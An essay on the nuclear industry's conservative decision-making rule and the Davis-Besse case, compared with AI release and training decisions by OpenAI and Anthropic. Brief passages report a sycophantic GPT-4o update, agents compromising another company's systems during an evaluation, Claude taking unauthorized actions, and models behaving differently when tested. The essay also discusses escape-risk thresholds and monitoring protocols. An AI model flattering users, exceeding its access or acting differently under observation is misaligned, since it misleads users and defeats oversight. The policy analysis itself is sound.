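# Conservative decision-making in nuclear safety and its use in AI training and release decisions

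## What the nuclear rule says

Conservative decision-making is a norm of the nuclear power industry. When the people running a reactor are unsure what condition it is in, they take the safe course, even if that means producing less electricity or none. The burden of proof is on whoever proposes an action that affects the plant's safety, and they must show that it is safe before going ahead. Operators learn the norm as part of safety culture, the industry's term for the shared values and behaviours by which an organisation puts safety ahead of competing goals. Artificial intelligence companies face the same problem when they decide whether to train or release a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level yet built, without being sure what it will be able to do.

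Three organisations wrote the most important texts. The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to set standards and inspect plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is INPO's international counterpart. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US government's nuclear regulator.

### From Three Mile Island to a written rule

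INPO counts attitudes towards safety and regulation among the causes of the Three Mile Island accident, alongside hardware, procedures and training. Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later introduced the phrase "safety culture" in their 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident, according to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in his foreword to its *INSAG-15* (2002) that engineered safeguards and formal management systems are essential, but a company also has to win its workforce's commitment to safety.

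An operator on a night shift can't do much with that sentiment. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) came closer to an instruction. An industry advisory group drew it up after the discovery of a badly degraded reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant. Its fourth principle gives operators the authority to put the plant in a safe condition when conditions are unexpected or uncertain. Staff are to act conservatively "when understanding is incomplete" and to distinguish "allowable" choices from prudent ones. In a 2009 addendum, a second advisory group named three situations in which managers must make sure the reactor is shut down: when procedures require it, when the margin for safe operation has shrunk unacceptably, and when the reactor's condition is uncertain.

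The 2004 principles contain no sentence about who has to produce the evidence. That requirement seems to have come from the regulator. By October 2011, NRC inspectors were already using a standard under which a plant's owner had to show that a proposed action was safe and could not demand that objectors show it was unsafe. INPO, the NRC and others then merged their vocabularies in a series of workshops. INPO published the result in December 2012 as *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (document 12-012), and WANO published a nearly identical text under the same title in May 2013 (PL 2013-1).

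### The wording

INPO describes ten traits of a healthy safety culture, and Decision-Making is one of them. Decisions that affect nuclear safety should be "systematic, rigorous, and thorough". Operators have the authority to put the plant in a safe condition when conditions are unexpected or uncertain, and they understand that others expect them to use it. Senior leaders "support and reinforce conservative decisions". Beneath this general statement INPO lists three attributes:

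- DM.1, Consistent Process: people use the same systematic approach each time they decide, and bring in risk insights where appropriate.
- DM.2, Conservative Bias: people prefer "prudent choices over those that are simply allowable", and they establish that a proposed action is "safe in order to proceed"; nobody has to prove it unsafe before the work can stop.
- DM.3, Accountability for Decisions: a single person answers for each nuclear safety decision.

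WANO's version of DM.2 puts "For example" before the sentence about showing that an action is safe, which makes that sentence an illustration of conservative bias. INPO states it as a separate requirement, so INPO's version is the better source for anyone who wants the stricter rule.

A separate trait, Questioning Attitude, includes a similar rule. Under attribute QA.2, Challenge the Unknown, "Individuals stop when faced with uncertain conditions", and they evaluate and manage the risks before continuing. This applies to technicians as much as to control room staff. The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language*, the regulator's 2014 edition of the shared vocabulary, gives examples. If a procedure is unclear, or workers cannot carry it out as written, they stop until someone resolves the problem. If an instrument gives an abnormal reading, they investigate it thoroughly rather than assume the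 instrument is broken.

### Five parts

The rule has five parts, and it helps to take them separately, because someone could adopt one without the others.

The rule applies in unexpected or uncertain conditions. Operators follow it when what they see differs from what they expected, or when they cannot tell what state the plant is in, even if they have no evidence of danger.

The default is a safe condition, which for a reactor usually means shut down and cooled. A reactor that has been shut down but has lost its cooling is still unsafe, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. INPO lists this decay heat among the special hazards of nuclear technology. The default also requires that a safe state exists and that the crew knows how to reach it.

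The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. INPO doesn't specify who decides whether an action is safe or how strong the evidence must be, and its Decision-Making trait gives no confidence level or tolerable failure rate. In a nuclear plant, the licence, procedures and safety analysis fill much of that gap. A field that adopts the rule without them has no standard for how much evidence is enough.

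DM.2's preference for prudent choices over merely allowable ones is not limited to cases of uncertainty. In an invented example, a plant may run for a set number of days with one of its two backup generators out of service, and forecasters expect a violent storm tomorrow. A manager who justifies continuing to run by citing the permitted number of days has complied with the limit but has not followed DM.2, because that shows only that running is allowable, not that it is prudent.

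The last part is the operator's authority to act, with senior leaders' support. The NRC covers this under DM.3, which states that the licensed operators on shift have both the authority and the responsibility to make the plant safe. Without this authority, operators would have to call someone with a production target before they could act on the other four parts. The 2009 addendum therefore calls for managers to reward people who stop operations for safety reasons, and INPO asks executives to watch for conflicting messages that their own production decisions may send.

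### The burden of proof in numbers

An invented example, not specific to nuclear safety, shows how much a decision can depend on the burden of proof. An engineer runs 300 independent trials of a new procedure and sees no failures. The people in charge will tolerate a failure rate of up to 0.1% and must decide whether to go ahead.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

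(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 trials the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. That is ten times the tolerable rate. A procedure that fails 0.5% of the time, five times too often, would still come through 300 trials without a failure about 22% of the time.

Under "stop only if shown unsafe", they go ahead, since there is no evidence in the results of a failure rate above 0.1%. Even one failure would not stop them if they required the same 95% confidence from objectors. A procedure that fails at exactly the tolerable rate has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials, so it would take two failures to show that the rate is too high. Under "proceed only if shown safe", they wait until the upper bound falls to 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the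 number of trials needed to roughly 4,700.

So two groups can agree on every fact about the same 300 results and still make opposite decisions. The arithmetic also makes the results look stronger than they are, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same easy case 3,000 times, for example, would prove very little.

### Neighbouring ideas

The nuclear rule differs from the precautionary principle in that it governs conduct inside an activity that a regulator has already licensed. It applies to particular people, who sometimes have only minutes to act, and it relies on a safe state that they know how to reach. Someone can follow it strictly and still support building many new reactors. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns whether governments should act. Under it, a lack of full scientific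 certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version does not place the burden of proof on the developer of a technology. Stronger versions do, and in that respect they resemble DM.2.

Engineering safety margins are also different from conservative decision-making, although the word "conservative" is used for both. A margin is the difference between what a component has to bear and what it can bear. WANO covers margins under another trait, in attribute WP.2. Engineers also build conservatism into their calculations. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) gives the example of assuming a higher radiation dose from an accident than the best estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The forum finds too much conservatism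 in such cases relatively common, with symptoms that include needless size, complexity and cost. Engineers do this work in advance, while conservative decision-making applies when the plant may no longer match their calculations. The two are connected because a badly eroded margin is one of the grounds for shutting down.

The nuclear rule differs most sharply from weighing expected costs and benefits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stopping a plant costs $1 million, while keeping it running carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 billion accident. The expected loss from keeping it running is $500,000, so the calculation favours doing so. Under the nuclear rule, the $1 million does not count as evidence that keeping the plant running is safe. Somebody would have to establish the 1 in 10,000 figure and show that the risk is acceptable, and in uncertain conditions nobody knows that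 probability. Probabilities can still inform the decision, as the "risk insights" of DM.1. Regulators may weigh benefits where operators may not. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, as the NRC quotes it, directs the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power along with safety when it makes licensing decisions.

The rule accepts some risk, since no running reactor can be free of it. Under QA.2 people evaluate and manage risks and then proceed, and under QA.4 they plan for "inherent risk" while still expecting to succeed. INPO also acknowledges that plants exist to produce electricity, and it calls safety, production and cost control "quite complementary" when leaders take a long-term view. That is plausible over a decade, since a damaged reactor sells no power. It is less reassuring on the night of a shutdown, when the utility loses revenue and nobody can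 see the accident it may have prevented.

### What the NRC adopted, and when

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) is not the source of the rule, though parts of it sound similar. The Commission defines nuclear safety culture in terms of a collective commitment to emphasise safety over competing goals. It adds that the traits of such a culture matter particularly "in goal conflict situations", such as those involving production, schedule and cost. But decision-making is not one of the nine traits it lists. The nearest is Questioning Attitude, under which people avoid complacency and challenge existing conditions. The Commission's wording for that trait includes no instruction to stop, no safe state and no burden of proof.

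The NRC also cannot enforce the statement. It said it could have made a regulation but judged a policy statement the better way to engage those it regulates, including hospitals and industrial radiographers as well as power plants.

At a public workshop in December 2011, NRC and industry representatives sorted their various terms under the nine traits, found that they needed a tenth, decision-making, and judged it equally important. The tenth trait is in INPO 12-012 and in the *Common Language*, which the NRC published in March 2014 as NUREG-2165. The NRC noted the difference between the lists of nine and ten traits in a 2014 brochure, *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. Its web page on the policy, also titled *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, still listed nine traits in December 2025.

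The idea was not new to the agency's reactor staff. An older list for reactor oversight, *Safety Culture Components*, already describes "conservative decision-making" as using conservative assumptions, considering consequences and maintaining design margins. (Mixing margins into the definition can't have helped anyone keep the two apart.)

NUREG-2165 is not binding either; the NRC describes it as informational. The trait's limited regulatory force came from inspections. When inspectors found that a plant had fallen short, they could label the finding with its main cause. The NRC's *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019) lists Conservative Bias as label H.14 and Challenge the Unknown as H.11. These labels did not make a lack of conservative bias a violation in itself.

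Conservative Bias is losing its separate label. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), the staff proposed replacing the 23 labels with three broad ones, to reduce subjectivity and save the time that inspectors and plant owners spent choosing among them. The Commission agreed in January 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). By August the NRC was inviting a plant owner, in the inspection letter *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), to dispute a "cross-cutting area assignment", the new and broader kind of label. Conservative Bias now falls under Human Performance, which also covers training, documentation and teamwork, so readers will no longer be able to tell from the label alone whether inspectors thought a plant had gone ahead without showing it was safe.

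## How the rule works and fails in nuclear plants

The NRC doesn't enforce conservative decision-making directly, so the pressure to follow it comes from licences, inspectors, other operators and money.

### What gives the rule force

A plant's licence settles many safety decisions in advance. It includes technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may run and deadlines for acting when it goes outside them. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, operators may keep running with up to 1 gallon a minute of cooling water leaking from places they haven't identified. If they find any leak through the pressure boundary (the reactor vessel and the other parts that hold the pressurised water in), they have to shut down within 36 hours, so they don't need to debate whether shutting down is prudent. But such limits cover only hazards that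 someone foresaw, and this one applies only once the crew has found the leak.

The NRC also licenses the control room operators, who have the authority to shut the reactor down. In an emergency, a federal rule lets a senior operator approve a departure from the licence if this is needed immediately to protect the public.

The NRC has inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown, but it rarely does. In the 28 years up to 2004, it ordered only one operating plant to shut down. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, where control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

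INPO staff visit plants periodically, follow their operating data continuously and pass on the best practices they find. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, calling this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

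The companies have a financial reason to put up with this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, a large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator of large US reactors pays towards the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. The company that caused the accident owes the same amount per reactor as the others. Because the bill is shared, companies have a rather weak incentive to run their own plants safely but a good incentive to monitor each other's. They also share a political risk. Camacho writes that the utilities set up INPO on the premise that a single accident could ruin them all.

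### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

All these arrangements were in place at Davis-Besse, an 882-megawatt plant on Lake Erie in Ohio that FirstEnergy owned and ran. A steel head, 18 feet across and 6 inches thick, closed the top of the reactor vessel. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it to carry the control rod drives. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but can eat through carbon steel if it leaks out and stays wet.

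In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles of this kind. Such a crack can grow until the water pressure throws the nozzle out of the head and leaves a hole. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why their reactors would be safe until a later inspection. The inspection required a shutdown. All of them offered to meet the deadline except the operators of Davis-Besse and of one reactor at the D.C. Cook plant.

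FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned refuelling shutdown on 31 March 2002 because it wanted to limit its workers' radiation dose, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). It had also told the NRC that stopping early could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

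The NRC's staff had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In mid-September the staff judged that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were applying, and they later doubted that one too. They drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November.

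At the end of the month the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to avert the order. The next day the company offered to run the reactor 7°F cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials later described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". The agency also later learned that the assigned operator would do this on top of his regular duties.

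FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February and found cracked nozzles, much as the NRC's staff had predicted. On 6 March, during repairs, one of the nozzles tipped sideways, which it could not have done in solid steel. Workers cleared the boric acid from around it and found a cavity the next day. The NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives the cavity's size as about 5 inches long and 4 to 5 inches across at its widest. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving about 3/8 inch of stainless steel lining. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had started to bulge and crack.

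If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. If the emergency systems had then failed, the core could have melted. In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head would have lasted 2 to 13 months from 16 February. The low end falls about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy had first asked for.

### The estimate behind the delay

Some of the NRC officials who accepted the February date relied on a calculation. The staff had put the chance of a nozzle failure at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives the added risk of core damage:

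(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

That is about 1 in 18,500 a year, roughly as large as the plant's existing estimated risk of core damage and more than five times the increase at which the NRC would normally refuse a licence change. NRC officials answered that the plant would run the risk for only seven weeks. GAO's consultants made the more basic objection that NRC staff had considered only cracks that could eject a nozzle and had left out corrosion of the head. The staff also had not estimated the uncertainty in their figure, which the consultants thought was large enough to make the figure of questionable value.

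The commissioners defended their staff when the agency's own Inspector General criticised the decision. In the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), they argued that the cracks were within the predicted range and that the staff knew nothing of the corrosion. They called judging the decision by the corrosion "Monday-morning quarterbacking". They were right about the cracks, but a rule for uncertain conditions is meant to cover hazards that nobody has put into the calculation. The corrosion was also not so hard to predict. French operators had dealt with acid corrosion during the previous decade. According to an internal NRC memo from 1994, a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, though the danger was thought to be years away.

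### Which parts of the rule failed

INPO's written principles came later, so FirstEnergy wasn't breaking them. Still, four of the rule's five parts failed there in one way or another.

The plant's staff saw many unexpected conditions that were reasons to stop. Unidentified leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve the following year, but the leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25, still well above its old level. Workers had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Managers made the cleaning routine instead of stopping to find the source of the acid, and after that nobody saw the acid as a sign of uncertainty.

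The preference for prudent choices over merely allowable ones failed most clearly. The leakage stayed below the limit of 1 gallon a minute, so the NRC didn't press the company about it. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

People still dispute who bore the burden of proof. Formally, FirstEnergy did, since the NRC had asked for either an inspection or a justification. The Inspector General found that in practice the staff wanted "absolute proof" of a safety problem before they would close a plant. GAO called this a Catch-22, because proving a leak required an inspection, and an inspection required a shutdown. The commissioners denied this, saying the staff needed a proven leak only for an order based on a breach of the licence, and the draft order had a different basis. That is a fair legal point,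 but it doesn't explain why the agency accepted a risk estimate above its own guidelines.

Worse, some of the company's evidence was false. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC when they argued that the plant was safe to run past December. A jury later convicted two people and acquitted a third. Requiring the operator to prove that a plant is safe achieves little if the operator also controls the evidence and nobody checks it.

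Senior managers did not support conservative decisions. During the 2000 refuelling, the restart schedule determined how much acid workers had time to clean off the head. For more than a decade, the company had put off changes that would have made the head easier to inspect, mainly because of their cost. The harm came from managers' early decisions about what people would have time to look at. GAO describes no case of an operator trying to shut the reactor down and being overruled.

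Only the safe state worked as intended. The crew knew how to shut the reactor down, and when they finally did, the shutdown went without incident.

### Does a better culture go with better performance?

Davis-Besse is a single, unusually bad case. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) provides wider evidence by comparing a survey of nuclear workers with their plants' records. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, which owned the survey data.

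In the summer of 2010 the researchers invited 6,333 people, most of them chosen at random from staff lists, and 2,876 gave usable answers. These respondents came from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the United States. They rated statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers analyzed 60 of the statements. One was about whether decisions at the site reflected "a conservative approach to nuclear safety", and it is the study's closest measure of the rule.

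The researchers averaged the answers at each site and correlated them with 11 measures of performance, for 2010 and again for 2011. The measures included unplanned scrams (immediate reactor shutdowns), inspection findings, complaints to the NRC, and injuries. Sites with better culture scores did significantly better on six measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Those correlations ran from −0.26 to −0.45, which means that culture scores and each of these measures shared roughly 7% to 20% of their variation. The correlation with unplanned scrams was −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 in the next. Answers to the five decision-making questions correlated significantly with performance in 15 of the 22 comparisons, against 13 for the survey as a whole. The overall score had no significant relationship with injuries in either year.

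Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 tests, so safety culture and trouble at plants are probably related. But the design can't show what causes what, as Morrow and colleagues acknowledge. Safety culture may prevent trouble, working at a plant with little trouble may lead people to rate its culture highly, or good managers may produce both a strong culture and less trouble.

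The measures of plant safety also have problems. They are all indirect, because accidents are too rare to count. One is the level of NRC oversight, by which Davis-Besse looked fine until workers found the cavity. Another is the number of unplanned scrams, which goes up when an operator shuts the reactor down by hand because he doesn't understand what he is seeing, even though doing so follows the rule.

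### Expecting a culture without requiring one

Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thinks the NRC asks for too little. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) argues that the agency calls safety culture vital but leaves it optional, so it accepts a plant with none of the nine listed traits as readily as a plant with all of them. He also obtained an internal report in which staff at the NRC's office in Texas described pressure not to dissent. NRC staff can formally refuse to agree to a document, but one of them said the unwritten policy was "you will not — not concur".

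In 2004, the NRC told GAO that watching for early signs of declining safety at plants, as GAO wanted, would cross over into managing them. The objection has some merit, since a company ordered to have a good safety culture can easily produce the paperwork for one.

Lochbaum's later work also shows the NRC getting results without a binding rule. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), he describes how several control room operators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee told the NRC that managers were putting schedule ahead of safety. The agency sent the owner a letter in March 2016, and by April the owner had changed several senior managers. Lochbaum judges such interventions "both successful and sustainable", but he adds that in each case the owner had more information than the NRC and did little until the NRC stepped in.

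His figures on the NRC's own staff are harder to answer. In 2010, 8% said they could not report a suspected breach of the law without fear of reprisal, and by 2015 the share had risen to 13%. At Davis-Besse in 2003, 7% of workers said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation. These figures suggest that the NRC, which checked plants for a culture of open disagreement, did not reliably have one itself. They don't prove that it was worse than the plants it was correcting, because the questions differed.

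### What caution costs

Stopping a reactor is expensive. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. Seven weeks of output from Davis-Besse came to about a million megawatt-hours, worth about $30 million at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour.

Supporters of the rule reply that neglect costs more. By the time Davis-Besse was ready to restart in March 2004, FirstEnergy had spent about $640 million on the shutdown and the preparations. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, a backlog of safety problems closed three reactors in 1996 and nearly bankrupted the owner. Lochbaum concludes that managers who put production ahead of safety got neither. The examples are real, but he picked them from plants where the neglect came to light. A plant that shuts down for a false alarm loses money and gains nothing. The seven-week delay also did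 not cause the $640 million bill, because acid had been corroding the reactor for at least four years before the plant shut down. Caution would have cost least during the refuelling in 2000, when the reactor was already off.

Shutting down also has hazards. It changes the plant's temperature and pressure rapidly, and the crew must raise the power in careful steps to restart. Inspections expose workers to radiation, which was FirstEnergy's stated reason for wanting to wait. A reactor that is off still needs cooling, often while some of its backup equipment is taken apart for maintenance. In March 1990 a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia knocked out the outside power supply to a reactor that was shut down for refuelling. One backup generator was out of service and the other started but kept stopping, so the reactor had no cooling for 36 minutes. The operators restored cooling before any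 harm occurred. The rule requires operators to reach a safe condition, and sometimes that means holding the plant steady for an hour while they work out what is wrong.

### The start-ups

Several new reactor companies, some with Silicon Valley founders, are hesitating to join INPO. Camacho found that of nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics thought it "too early" to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors, and it questioned how well INPO's model suits such reactors. INPO acknowledges that it developed around large conventional plants, and it has invited the new companies onto a committee to help adapt its support. It also had confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was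 in early talks with another five. Many of the companies have only designs on paper, so they don't yet have control rooms for INPO to visit.

The NRC plans to inspect power plants less, and Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Yet some of the newest companies have not joined INPO, the organisation that does most to maintain that culture. Shared liability, which gives established operators a reason to police one another, is also weaker among these companies because the Price-Anderson pool covers only reactors of 100 megawatts or more. The owner of a single microreactor would pay nothing into the pool after someone else's accident. Insurers already use INPO's standards to set their terms, so they may supply some of the missing pressure when these companies buy cover.

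## Where the rule appears in AI decisions

People who want AI companies to learn from nuclear power usually cite its risk limits, inspections or backup systems, and seldom INPO's decision-making trait. Parts of the rule still appear in their proposals, and in some decisions that AI companies made without mentioning nuclear power.

### Appeals to nuclear practice

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest proposal. Before building or deploying a high-risk AI system, developers would have to show a regulator that certain risks stay below set limits. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. DM.2 sets the same burden of proof, but the paper takes it from the NRC's numerical safety goals and from other industries, including infant crib manufacturing.

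They also specify who decides and how much evidence is enough, which INPO leaves open. A regulator would decide, and would set a threshold for each kind of harm, such as 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for. They offer these figures only as illustrations and don't say what period they cover, so the yearly risk could be much higher than the threshold. If the 1 in 100,000 limit applied to each model and companies released a hundred models a year, the total risk could reach about 1 in 1,000 a year.

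Producing the evidence would be harder than setting the limit. A developer who relied on trials alone would need about 300,000 without a failure to support a figure of 1 in 100,000, and nobody can test 300,000 times whether a model escapes human control. Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. They conceded in 2024 that research on models' internals had not yet found anything that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

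They would also let regulators require an independent assessment of a company's safety culture, modelled on the IAEA's reviews of nuclear plants. Those reviewers watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organisation's past decisions. Examining past decisions looks the most useful for AI companies, because managers can coach staff for an interview more easily than they can change decisions they have already made.

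David Robinson made a looser comparison in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he wants leading AI companies to have layers of redundant safeguards, as aviation and nuclear power do, so that an inevitable human error does not "open a door to disaster". Such layers limit the harm from a mistake, whereas DM.2 governs what people do while they are still unsure. Davis-Besse had many layers, but its managers kept the plant running while acid ate through one of them. Robinson also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently in real use. If so, a developer's test results are weaker evidence than they appear, regardless of who bears the burden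 of proof.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use some nuclear language. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants companies to wait after training a new model before they use it for AI research. He calls this wait "a control rod" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). But a control rod governs the speed of a reaction, so the metaphor has little to do with the burden of proof. Neither company claimed to be applying the nuclear rule in the four decisions that follow.

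### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One threshold required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed this threshold. Its policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. It had been able to show this for every earlier model, but not for Opus 4. In one test, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had help from Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Nobody knew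 how much such a plan would help a real attacker.

Anthropic's policy left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. The company had to pay for extra filters and security controls, and users had some of their questions wrongly refused. Work never stopped, because Anthropic released the model and announced the safeguards on the same day. It called the safeguards provisional, which left it free to lift them if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

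Anthropic responded to uncertainty by releasing the model with more protection. A nuclear operator may also proceed with extra protection, but only if it is good enough. The extra measures at Davis-Besse were close to worthless, while Anthropic's were much more substantial. However, Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet, which makes the burden of proof easier to bear. About a week before the release, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model.

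### GPT-4o, April 2025

A month earlier, OpenAI had faced a much milder hazard and taken less care. It was about to update GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version's automated test results looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so it couldn't check the testers' impression with a measurement. It relied on the users' response and completed the release on 25 April.

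The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, which took about a day, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The testers' unease was like an odd reading on a control room instrument, which nuclear workers are supposed to investigate before carrying on. Investigating it would have delayed a routine update. In OpenAI's defence, it had a very good safe state because it could return to the previous version within a day. A company that can undo a release so quickly can reasonably accept weaker evidence beforehand, although it can't undo the effects of advice people have already followed. OpenAI then moved the burden of proof towards the people who wanted to launch by promising to block future launches over problems of this kind, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the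 user trials looked good.

### Astra, August 2026

Judging by its own statements, OpenAI was acting under uncertainty when it paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, as the nuclear rule would require. It did not yet know whether Astra, a model it had not released, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not "rule out" that Astra was at that level. Press accounts differ on what the company knew, and Forkast reported that on that day it had determined that Astra "had reached" the threshold. But on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra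 "may meet" it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold.

Astra's abilities were only one reason for the pause. In July, OpenAI's agents had compromised another company's systems during an evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI afterwards paused certain frontier reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. After 7 August, OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it held back its largest planned run for longer.

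OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure for the total cost. It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Each kind of work had to meet the new security requirements before it could resume. For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended. That run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold four days later.

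OpenAI made these decisions itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). DM.3 would require one person to answer for the decision, but OpenAI's statements didn't name such a person. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must answer for how the company handled the incident, because state attorneys general obtained commitments about this kind of decision.

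The closest match to the nuclear rule is a procedure that OpenAI described on 18 August. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, and they don't have to prove any danger first. The procedure's weakness is that it is slow for software that can attack other computers. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses the activity.

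In its September guidelines, OpenAI extended the idea to whole training runs. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that the company wants a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, a role nobody filled effectively at Davis-Besse. The training team has to respond, and then the head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research manager each have a veto. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published the guidelines.

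### A delay without an incident, November 2026

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also suspended external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models that year after three incidents, and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In mid-August, Anthropic still maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

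Anthropic's decision in November was different because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He explained that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and the security concern was mainly theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic knew that its safeguards fell short of what it wanted for the next generation, though it could not know how dangerous the model would be before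 training it.

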